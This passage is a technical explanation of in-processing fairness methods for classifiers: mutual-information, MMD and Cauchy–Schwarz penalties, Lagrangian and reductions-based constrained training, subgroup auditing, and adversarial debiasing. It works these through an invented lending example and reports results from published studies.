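Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group tells you about the prediction. Kamishima and colleagues made it a penalty in 2012, under the name Prejudice Remover:

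I = Σ p(g, d) log [p(g, d) / (p(g)p(d))]

The sum runs over every combination of group g and decision d, and it is zero only when group and decision are independent. It works for any number of groups and possible decisions, unlike a simple difference. Decisions have no useful slope, so Monnier and colleagues estimate p(g, d) by adding up the model's predicted probabilities. For the four applicants, this gives I = 0.046. But for a yes-or-no decision, the estimate depends only on each group's size and average score, so it is also zero whenever the averages match.

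Kernel measures compare whole distributions of scores. They use a function k that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as scores move apart, such as k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), where l sets how quickly it falls. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity of pairs within group A to the average within group B, then subtracts twice the average between the groups. If the two distributions are the same, these terms cancel. A related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), tests whether people with similar scores tend to have similar protected attributes, so it can handle an attribute with many values, such as age.

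Google's MinDiff, part of the TensorFlow machine-learning toolkit, uses MMD. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared MMD with an earlier penalty on correlation. On Adult, the baseline model was 84.5% accurate, with a 12-point gap in false positive rates between men and women. The correlation penalty could not bring the gap below 2 points, even when λ was high enough to cut accuracy to 65%. MMD brought it below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%. In one of Google's own classifiers, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and still 2.82 times with MMD. A very small l made MMD sensitive to any difference between the distributions, and accuracy dropped.

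### Penalties for equal opportunity

To adapt any of these penalties to equal opportunity, the engineer computes it only on people with a positive recorded label. The lender would compare the scores of the 360 people in group A who repaid with those of the 120 in group B who did. For equalized odds, it would add a second penalty computed on the people who defaulted. In MinDiff, a positive prediction is the bad outcome, such as a flagged comment, so the penalty compares examples whose true label is negative.

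Restricting the penalty to people with a positive label, as equal opportunity requires, leaves fewer examples to estimate it from. In the Adult dataset, only a quarter of people have a positive label, and Monnier and colleagues got weaker results for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, especially in small non-white subgroups.

The restricted penalty can also stop working in large networks, for the same reason that FairBatch can. Once a network fits every training record, it scores repayers in both groups close to 1, which leaves almost no gap to penalize. A demographic parity penalty still has a gap to penalize if the groups' recorded base rates differ.

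*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect with MinDiff on photographs of celebrities. The networks had to recognize blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. In a small network, a λ of 1.5 cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 48.8 points to 37.1. In the largest network, the gap went from 42.5 points to 41.6, a change well within the variation between runs.

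The researchers then added group-specific thresholds to bring every model's gap within 10 points, and compared the remaining errors. The largest network had an error rate of 5.76% without the penalty and 6.07% with it. Stopping training early lowered the penalized network's error to 4.70%, and "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the prediction loss falls below a set level, lowered it to 4.67%. Early stopping may account for some of the improvement by itself, but the error with early stopping fell from 5.45% at λ = 0.5 to 4.70% at λ = 1.5, which suggests that the penalty helped too. On a second set of images, flooding did little and early stopping worked better, so engineers would have to test both methods on their own data.

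### Equal scores can leave unequal decisions

The lender cares about decisions, but the penalties act on scores, a mismatch called the surrogate problem. Moving a score from 0.62 to 0.61 doesn't change the decision unless the cut-off lies between them. The selection rate therefore jumps when someone crosses the cut-off, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the model. Engineers use scores as a stand-in, or surrogate, because they change smoothly.

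Suppose two applicants in group A both score 0.6, and two in group B score 0.9 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty on average scores is zero and has no further effect on training. Yet at a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in A and half of B. MMD detects the difference between the two sets of scores, with a value of 0.22 when l = 0.5. If MMD reached zero, the groups would have equal selection rates at every cut-off. A lender with a single cut-off needs equal rates only there, so requiring them at every cut-off may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

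Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the covariance penalty unchanged but can greatly change the gap in selection rates. In the lender's baseline model, adding 20 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 30% for everyone. The gap in average scores stays at 30 points, while the gap in selection rates widens from 40 points to 46.7.

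The problem gets worse in flexible models, which can push a few people's scores far from the boundary. This evens out the averages while changing hardly any decisions. In one experiment on Adult, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the fairness setting had no effect on the selection gap unless they also forced the model to be simple. Across six data sets, more flexible models usually did worse on fairness under the covariance-type methods.

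Their alternative, SearchFair, checks the actual decisions. It uses a penalty with a sign, so that raising λ first reduces the advantage of the favoured group and eventually reverses it. The procedure takes the training records, a signed penalty and a range for λ, usually 0 to 1, and works as follows:

1. Train a model at each end of the range and confirm that the selection gaps have opposite signs.
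2. Train a model at the midpoint and measure its selection gap.
3. Keep the half of the range whose ends still have gaps of opposite signs, and repeat. Lohaus and colleagues used ten rounds.
4. Return whichever of the two remaining models has the smaller gap.

There is a proof that some λ in the range gives a gap of exactly zero. It assumes that the training problem is convex, which rules out ordinary deep networks, and that almost nobody scores exactly at the cut-off. The lender's group-only model breaks the second condition because at λ = 1.2 everyone in group A scores exactly at the cut-off, and the approval gap jumps from 100 percentage points to zero.

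In the tests, SearchFair's gaps were always close to zero, and only one rival method matched it. But the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. For demographic parity on Adult, SearchFair and the other methods that reached a small gap ended up close to a model that gives everyone the same answer.

### Noise from small batches

Training on small batches also causes a problem, because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gap. A random batch of 20 people from the lender's records contains, on average, 8 from group B, of whom 2.4 repaid. About 8% of batches contain no one from group B who repaid, so the equal opportunity penalty is undefined for them. Even with a whole data set, Zafar and colleagues could not fully close the gap for a racial category that made up 0.8% of Adult, because they had too few people to estimate the covariance well.

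For most penalties, the errors don't average out over many batches, because they aren't purely random. Suppose a model already gives both groups the same average score, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. In a batch with 12 people from A and 8 from B, the averages will differ by chance, and the expected squared gap is 0.3²/12 + 0.3²/8 = 0.019. A real gap of 0.14 would produce the same penalty. Training can reduce this false penalty by squeezing everyone's scores together, which lowers accuracy without making the groups more equal.

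*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its penalty has a bias of this kind and corrects it by using batches of random size, since a batch of fixed size may contain fewer than two members of a group. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) warns that simply computing a penalty batch by batch may keep training from settling and can even produce an unfair model. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) rewrites the penalty so that its batch estimates are right on average. Training then provably converges with any batch size, even a single record. A simpler option is to use very large batches. Monnier and colleagues used all 33,916 training records in Adult as a single batch, which is practical for a small network but not for a large one.

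### Two recent penalties

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty built from the same three average similarities as MMD. It adds the logarithms of the two within-group averages and subtracts twice the logarithm of the between-group average. It therefore depends on the ratio of the averages, while MMD depends on their difference, so it is less sensitive than MMD to the overall scale of the similarities.

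They tested it on four tabular data sets and one image data set, using ten random splits of each. The table shows the results on the Adult data set, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| MMD, on the network's internal features | 81.9% | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
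| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

All five penalties nearly closed the gap in selection rates, but only the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also narrowed the gap in true positive rates. The four older penalties widened it, as the Kamiran–Calders weights did on the same data. The pattern was the same for sex on a newer census data set. For race, all five penalties narrowed both gaps on Adult and the newer census data, so the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had a smaller advantage.

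The theoretical support for this is weaker than the experimental results. The paper proves that when both groups' scores follow bell curves, the Cauchy–Schwarz measure is never larger than KL divergence. But a smaller value doesn't make the measure a stricter test, and the proof doesn't explain why the gap in true positive rates should shrink. The penalty also needs tuning. On Adult, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the selection gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, but raising it to 0.1 widened the gap. Since the developers ran these tests themselves, independent benchmarks are a better guide to how the penalties rank.

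MIFair uses mutual information to handle several attributes at once. On Adult, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race and relationship status into eight groups, the smallest with about 2% of the records. With a high enough λ, the selection rates of every pair of groups came within 20 percentage points of each other. They call that range acceptable, but it would allow a lender to approve 60% of one group and 40% of another. They also trained a network to sort photographs into three hair colours, with four groups defined by sex and whether the person was chubby. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information between group and prediction by 96% and lowered accuracy by at most 9.1%.

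A comparison with an older penalty, on Adult with 20 groups, is harder to interpret. Disparity was measured by adding up how far each group's selection rate was from the overall rate. Without a penalty, the total was 1.10 and accuracy was 84.6%. At half of the maximum λ, MIFair reached 0.61 with 83.4% accuracy, while the older method reached 0.02 with 76.0%. The older method's result is close to that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be about 75% accurate and have no disparity. MIFair kept much more of its predictive value but left more than half of the original disparity.

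## Training under a fixed limit on the group gap

With a penalty, the engineer has to find out by trial how large a gap each value of λ leaves. The alternative is to choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and let training work out how much pressure it takes to get there:

minimize error, subject to gap ≤ ε

Training can enforce such a limit by putting a price on breaking it. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, also written λ, and the quantity to minimize becomes

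L = error + λ × (gap − ε)

This looks like the penalized loss, except that λ changes during training. It rises while the gap is above the limit and falls while the gap is below it, but never below zero. Suppose the limit is 20 percentage points and each update changes λ by a tenth of the difference between the gap and the limit. At a gap of 40 points, λ rises by 0.02, and at a gap of 15 points, it falls by 0.005.

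The engineer no longer has to guess the scale of λ, because a limit of 20 points means the same thing for every fairness measure. If the baseline model already meets the limit, the weight on the gap drops to zero and training optimizes only accuracy. With a penalty, training would keep giving up accuracy to shrink the gap.

### The reductions method

The standard method of this kind comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). It reduces the problem to a series of ordinary weighted training runs, so it works with any training procedure that accepts weights.

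The limit enters as a set of inequalities. Demographic parity needs two for each group g:

P(D = 1 | G = g) − P(D = 1) ≤ ε

P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = g) ≤ ε

The demographic parity constraints compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate. In the invented lender's baseline model, group A is 16 percentage points above the overall rate and group B is 24 points below it. Two groups require four inequalities, because each group's gap has an upper and a lower limit. Equalized odds requires eight, four for people who repaid and four for people who defaulted.

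Each inequality k has its own price λₖ, and training becomes a game between two players. A learner chooses models to make the error plus the charges as small as possible. A price-setter chooses prices to make the same total as large as possible, with a cap C on the sum of the prices. The game starts with a number θₖ = 0 for every inequality, and each round goes as follows:

1. The price-setter computes λₖ = C e^(θₖ) / (1 + Σ e^(θⱼ)).
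2. The learner trains a model on records weighted according to these prices.
3. The price-setter measures how far the new model exceeds each limit (a negative number if it stays within it), multiplies this by a step size η and adds the result to θₖ.
4. The algorithm averages the models and the prices from all rounds so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance ν by switching to something else.

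The third step is the exponentiated-gradient update, named because adding to θₖ multiplies e^(θₖ). With η = 2 and a limit of 5 points, group A is 11 points over its upper limit, so the term for that limit is multiplied by e^0.22 = 1.25. The inequality that stops group A from falling too far below the overall rate is satisfied with 21 points to spare, so its term is multiplied by 0.66. Within a few rounds, most of the total weight is on the limits that the models are breaking.

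The output is a mixture of all the trained models. For each new applicant, the lender picks one model at random and follows its decision. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, on the training data, the mixture's error is at most 2ν above the lowest error of any mixture within the limits. Also on this data, the mixture exceeds no limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/C, which is about 1 percentage point when C = 100 and ν = 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is roughly true for simple models but not for deep networks.

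### One round for the invented lender

In each round, the learner incurs a penalty of 1 for refusing someone who repaid or approving someone who defaulted. Approving anyone in group g adds λ_g/p_g − (λ_A + λ_B) to the penalty, where p_g is the group's share of the records and λ_g is the multiplier on the group's upper limit minus the multiplier on its lower limit. For example, if λ_A = 0.06 and λ_B = 0, approving someone from group A raises the penalty by 0.06/0.6 − 0.06 = 0.04, and approving someone from group B changes it by 0/0.4 − 0.06 = −0.06.

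| Group and label | Cost of approval | Cost of refusal | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.04 | 1 | 0.96 |
| A, defaulted | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| B, repaid | −0.06 | 1 | 1.06 |
| B, defaulted | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. If the model takes group as an input, the best model for these weights approves people in group A whose chance of repaying is above 52% and people in group B whose chance is above 47%. The lender's three score bands have repayment chances of 80%, 40% and 10%, so no decision changes yet, and the penalty on the group gap keeps rising.

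For simplicity, λ_B is held at zero. When λ_A reaches 0.2, the cut-off for group B is 40%, the score of the middle band. Just below this value of λ_A, the learner refuses that band, which leaves group B 24 points below the overall selection rate. Just above it, the learner approves the band and the gap falls to 12 points. If the limit is 18 points, λ_A therefore hovers around 0.2 while the learner switches between the two models. An equal mixture of the two meets the limit exactly and has an accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 76.8% for the single model that stays within the limit.

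One advantage Agarwal and colleagues list is that the method needs the group only during training. But withholding the group from the model can lead to strange decisions. In the example, each model could only approve or refuse a whole band, and three-quarters of the bottom band belongs to group B. Under a limit of zero, the penalty on the gap would settle at about 1.37. For 86% of applicants, the mixture would use a model that approves the top and bottom bands and refuses the middle one, so it would approve people with a 10% chance of repaying and refuse people with a 40% chance. Overall accuracy would be 56.5%. A real lender would have more features and therefore less extreme options, but the limit would still push the learner towards whichever features stand in for the group.

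### Which criteria fit

The proofs require that a mixture's rate on each measure is the average of its models' rates. This is true when the rate is calculated over a set of people fixed before the model makes any decisions, such as everyone in group B or everyone in group B who repaid. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal overall accuracy all use rates of this kind.

Predictive parity compares repayment rates among the people a model approves, and these rates don't simply average when two models are mixed. In group B, the lender's baseline approves 80 people, of whom 64 repay (80%), and the model with the lower cut-off approves 160, of whom 96 repay (60%). An equal mixture of the two approves 120 people on average, of whom 80 repay, which is 66.7% rather than the halfway figure of 70%. The selection rates do average, since they are 20% and 40% for the two models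 and exactly 30% for the mixture. Calibration has the same problem as predictive parity because it groups people by a score that the model assigns.

### Tests on four data sets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult (48,842 records), COMPAS (7,918), a study of US law graduates taking the bar exam (20,649) and a Dutch census (60,420). They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on three-quarters of each data set, with limits from 0.1 to 10 points, and evaluated them on the rest. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the method matched or beat group-specific thresholds, the Kamiran–Calders weights and relabelling.

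The thresholds made the gap indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the reductions method made at a similar gap. The weights often left a substantial gap. Most methods removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, and the main exception was the Dutch census. Every model in these tests had the protected attribute as an input, so the results don't show how well the reductions method works when the lender can't use group membership at decision time.

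### Identical applicants, different decisions

A randomized mixture can treat identical people differently. In the lender's equal mixture, each of the 80 people in group B's middle band has a 50% chance of approval, so two of them with the same income and payment history may get opposite decisions. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive the same treatment. The same objection applies to Hardt and colleagues' lottery for equalized odds.

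Chance affects only the applicants on whom the models disagree, but in this example that is still 80 people, or 8% of applicants. The lender could instead draw one model at random and use it for everyone, which would treat identical applicants alike. But the limit would then hold only on average over possible draws, and group B's rate would be either 24 or 12 points below the overall rate.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version without randomness, called grid search. The engineer trains one model at each of a range of penalty weights on the gap and keeps the model with the best balance of error and gap. On the training data, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps, but on test data its results were very close to those of the mixture. The method is suitable only when there are few groups. For demographic parity, the engineer has one weight to vary with two groups and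 three with four groups. Equalized odds with four groups requires six.

Engineers can also have the models in the mixture vote, but this can push the gap back above the limit. If the lender's mixture used the baseline for 60% of applicants and the other model for 40%, a weighted vote would always follow the baseline, and the gap would return to its original size.

### Prices for neural networks

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) tries to solve two further difficulties that neural networks raise. The first, the surrogate problem, is that a model can satisfy a limit on the smooth stand-in for the selection rate but break the limit on actual decisions, or the reverse.

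The proxy-Lagrangian method trains the model on a differentiable proxy for the group gap but adjusts the penalty weight using the actual gap in the model's decisions. This works because only the model's updates require gradients. Updating the weight requires only the size of the gap, which can be found by counting decisions. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, the proxy gives a gap of 12, and the actual gap is 4. The weight falls because the model already meets the limit. If the weight were based on the proxy, it would rise and reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

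The second difficulty is that there may be no single model and set of penalty weights from which neither player can gain by changing. Such a pair exists in a convex problem, but with a neural network the model and the weights may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. A mixture of models solves this too, and Cotter and colleagues proved that it needs at most one model more than the number of limits. In practice, they save a model at regular intervals during a single training run, then solve a small linear program to find the mixture of saved models with the lowest error that meets the limits.

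They tried this on the Adult dataset with four limits. The true positive rates for women, men, Black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall true positive rate. The table shows test results and gives the two groups' rates relative to the overall rate.

| Method | Models in mixture | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
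| Stand-in for both players, all saved models | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Stand-in for both players, best mixture | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True gap for the price, all saved models | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| True gap for the price, best mixture | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the stand-in, training overcorrected. Black people's true positive rate went from well below the overall rate to well above it, and accuracy fell. When the penalty followed the true gap, the best mixture came within a point of every limit and made no more errors than the baseline. It met the limits on the training data, and the small shortfall appeared only on new people. The experiment confirms that using the true gap helps, but it used linear models, so it doesn't test the method on the networks that motivated it.

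A Lagrange multiplier also works better with small batches than a squared penalty. It multiplies the signed difference between the groups, so chance differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many batches. Cotter and colleagues point out that a penalty applied only when a limit is exceeded lacks this advantage, because the algorithm would have to check the whole data set to determine whether the penalty applies.

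Large networks can still exceed the limit, because the penalty responds only to the gap in the training data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal. They used grid search because a mixture would have required storing every intermediate network. With the limit set at 1 point, the gap (the sum of the differences in true positive and true negative rates) was 6.7 points on the training images and 20.3 on the test images.

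Their remedy changes the loss so that the network must classify rarer groups by a wider margin. The test gap fell to 2.8 points, although the training gap was still 5.3. They used test results to choose the settings for both methods. FIFA has more settings to choose, so the comparison probably favors it somewhat, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 17 points.

Software for this kind of training is still developing. *humancompatible.train* (2025) is a Python toolkit that implements several algorithms for training networks under limits when each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gap. An earlier library, Cooper, focuses on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds to the Lagrange multiplier term a penalty that grows with the square of the amount over the limit. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural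 Networks* (2025) compares algorithms for the same task.

### Several outcomes and several criteria

The reductions method handles yes-or-no decisions, but a lender might sort applicants into low, standard and high interest rates. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extended the method to any number of outcomes by writing a pair of inequalities for each combination of group and outcome. For two groups and three interest rates, demographic parity needs 12 inequalities. In every round, the method gives each training record a weight for each outcome, and the learner treats the outcome with the largest weight as the correct answer.

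The tests used logistic regression on seven data sets with three or more outcomes. In 90.5% of comparisons, at least one version of the method improved on the ordinary model in fairness or predictive quality without doing worse on the other. Predictions got noticeably worse mainly on the two data sets with the most outcomes. One data set grades wines and treats the type of wine as the protected attribute, so not all the tests resemble decisions about people.

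The method can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. On Adult, limiting only the gap in selection rates widened the gap in true positive rates, as the Kamiran–Calders weights and several penalties also did. Enforcing both criteria narrowed the gaps on every measure in all three data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, though usually by a little less than a limit aimed at one measure did.

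A useful model can't meet both criteria exactly when base rates differ. If the lender's groups had the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, equal selection rates would require 0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f. That is true only if t = f, so people who repay would be no more likely to get a loan than people who default. Boubekraoui and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.05 in their main tests, which leaves some room for a useful model.

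### Fair by race and by sex, unfair to Black women

A limit protects only the groups that the engineer names. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that approves all Black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race. It therefore meets demographic parity for sex and for race, yet it refuses every Black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

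It also happens with real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which reweighting, adversarial training and group-specific thresholds often equalized the rates for each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

The engineer could add a limit for every combination of protected attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and attributes such as age have many more values. Protecting every possible set of people is impossible, since any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from those attributes, such as whether a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold.

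There are too many such subgroups to set a separate penalty for each, so an auditor replaces the penalty-setter and searches for the worst-treated subgroup. This search is a learning problem. If a rule that uses only race and sex can predict the model's decisions better than a constant guess, the people it picks out have a different selection rate from everyone else. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution in the worst case, but ordinary training methods often find a good answer.

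In each round, the auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation under the average of all models so far and puts the whole penalty on it. The learner then trains a new model against the average of the auditor's past choices. This simple version is guaranteed to converge only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. A slower version, which adds random noise to the learner's losses, has a guarantee for a finite number of rounds.

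The size of a violation is the subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the distance between its rate and the overall rate. For demographic parity, a limit of 0.01 allows the selection rate of a subgroup with 10% of the population to differ from the overall rate by 10 percentage points, and that of a subgroup with 2% to differ by 50. Some allowance for small subgroups is necessary because their rates are hard to estimate, but it gives the smallest subgroups the least protection.

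Kearns and colleagues tested the simple version on data from 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups using 18 attributes, mostly the racial makeup of the population and police force, and average income by race. The method roughly equalized false positive rates across all these subgroups and still predicted better than a model that labels every community low-crime, which is wrong about 30% of the time. They measured all results on the training data, so the experiment shows that the game can find such a model, but not that the model would be as fair in new communities.

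## Training against an adversary that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing trains a second neural network, called the adversary, alongside the decision model to guess each person's group from the decision model's output. The adversary's role is similar to that of the auditor in Kearns and colleagues' method, a model that learns where the decisions are unfair. If the output improves the guesses, it carries information about the group, and training changes the decision model to remove that information. The engineer doesn't have to choose a formula for the gap between groups, because the adversary can in principle learn to use any difference between their scores.

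The best-known version comes from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). It is easy to obtain because two well-known fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, include adversarial debiasing, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025).

### The predictor and the adversary

The model that makes the decisions is called the predictor. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score. Suppose it receives the baseline model's scores for the invented lender's 1,000 applicants. Without the scores, it does best by always guessing group A, which is correct for 60% of applicants. With them, it can guess A for the top and middle bands and B for the bottom band, which is correct for 360 + 160 + 240 = 760 applicants, or 76%. Its lowest possible cross-entropy loss falls from 0.67 to 0.54. If the scores contained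 no information about the group, that loss would stay at 0.67.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. Of the lender's 480 repayers, 360 (75%) belong to group A, and the adversary can learn that from the label whatever the predictor does. But among repayers in the top band, 288 of 352 (82%) belong to group A. Training penalizes the predictor only for this extra information in the score. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with a positive label.

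### One training step

Each step updates both networks. The adversary uses ordinary gradient descent to lower its own loss, L_A. The predictor moves its parameters in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the prediction loss and ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to the predictor's parameters. The projection is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it prevents the predictor from improving in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term pushes the adversary's loss up, and α sets how hard.

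Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with ∇L_P = (3, 1), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. The projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A is (3, 0), so the update is (3, 1) − (3, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.1. The table compares this update with simpler rules, using the slopes to estimate how each loss changes.

| Rule | Update | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
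|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (3, 1) | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| Last term only, no projection | (2.5, 1) | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Projection only | (0, 1) | −0.10 | 0 |
| Full rule | (−0.5, 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Without the projection, the step makes the group easier to guess, even though the rule includes a term meant to make it harder. The full rule makes the group harder to guess, but in this example it also makes the predictions slightly worse, which can happen whenever the two goals conflict strongly. The projection alone would not be enough in practice, because slopes from small batches are noisy and some steps would help the adversary by accident.

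### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved that if both networks converge, the adversary can guess the group no better with the predictor's scores than without them. They assumed that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the predictor's, so that neither network can get stuck at a false optimum. They also assumed that some setting of the predictor gives everyone the same score. They acknowledged that neural networks rarely meet these conditions.

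A second proof shows that the predictor satisfies demographic parity if the adversary makes the best possible use of the scores and still guesses the group no better than it would without them. The adversary must use the scores this well because a weak one can fail even when the scores reveal the group. For example, an adversary that can only fit a straight line misses the same differences as the penalty on average scores.

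### Cancelling a proxy with a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on invented data. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, and a hidden quantity is on average 1 point higher in group 1. The model sees the group, r, and a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity, u. It has to predict whether a second noisy measurement is above zero. Ordinary training produced roughly the first of these models, and training against an adversary produced the second:

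ordinary score = σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

debiased score = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

Here σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a number into a probability. Because u averages 1 point higher in group 1, the weight of −0.6 on r cancels the advantage u gives that group. A person in group 1 with u = 1.5 and a person in group 0 with u = 0.5 are each half a point above their group's average. The ordinary model gives them 85% and 59%, and the debiased model gives both 71%.

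Deleting r would not have achieved this, since u would still have favoured group 1. But like group-specific thresholds, the debiased model uses each person's group to make decisions, so a lender would face the same legal objection. The method can also run without the group as an input, but the predictor then has to base its corrections on other features.

### The Adult result, group by group

The main test used a logistic regression predictor on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal. Training against the adversary lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and made the false positive and false negative rates nearly equal for women and men.

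| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| False positives | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| False negatives | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| True negatives | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
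| Share of positive predictions that are right | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Equality came mostly from more false positives for women and fewer true positives for men. The debiased model labelled 195 more women as high earners, but only 2 more correctly. It labelled 386 fewer men as high earners, and 222 of the lost labels had been correct. If a lender had used these predictions to approve people, high-earning women would have gained almost nothing.

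The selection-rate gap shrank from 17 points to 10, so the model also moved towards demographic parity. But predictive parity got much worse. Before debiasing, positive predictions were about equally accurate for both sexes, and afterwards their accuracy differed by 26 points. Women made up a third of the test set but accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors.

Lowering the cut-off for women would normally add some true positives along with the false ones. Here the true positive rate for women hardly moved while their false positive rate more than doubled, so the model became worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones. The cause is probably equalized odds itself. The baseline seems to have separated high from low earners better among women than among men, and equalized odds requires equal error rates for both groups, which removes that advantage. Hardt and colleagues'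 lottery removes it too.

Neither of the remaining differences in error rates was statistically significant, but the test set contained only 590 high-earning women, so a 4-point gap in true positive rates would not have been significant either. Zhang and colleagues did not try group-specific thresholds on the same predictor, so the experiment can't show whether the adversary did better than changing the thresholds would have.

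### Keeping the training stable

The first attempts on Adult got stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves even though better ones exist. The resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped to increase α during training, setting it to √t at step t. Early training then focuses on predicting income, and the adversary's influence relative to that goal grows later. To keep training stable as α grows, they made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The product of α and the step size then shrinks as 1/√t, so the adversary changes the parameters less over time.

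The surrogate problem also affects the adversary, because its input is scores, while equalized odds concerns decisions. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a learned factor that multiplies the log-odds of each score. With a factor of 20, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9997 and 0.0003, which are almost the same as a yes and a no.

Even with these changes, they described the method as "often touchy" and warned that the wrong settings quickly make training diverge. Later results fit that description. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial model on Adult from five random starting points. The gap in selection rates averaged 6.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so some runs nearly closed the gap and others left much of it. With an HSIC penalty on the predictions, the gap averaged 1.9 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adversarial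 training has also been hard to control in benchmark tests.

### Gradient reversal and adversaries inside the model

An adversary can also try to guess the group from the predictor's internal values. A neural network turns a person's features into a list of internal numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that. If the representation contains no information about the group, neither does any score computed from it. This requirement is stricter than equal scores and may reduce accuracy more, but it also covers other models that engineers later build on the same representation.

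Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained such a network by gradient reversal, a technique Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. They put an extra layer between the representation and the adversary. This layer passes numbers through unchanged when the network computes its outputs, but multiplies the gradients by −λ when training sends them back. The adversary therefore learns to guess the group as usual, while the layers that produce the representation learn to make guessing harder, and a single ordinary training procedure updates them all.

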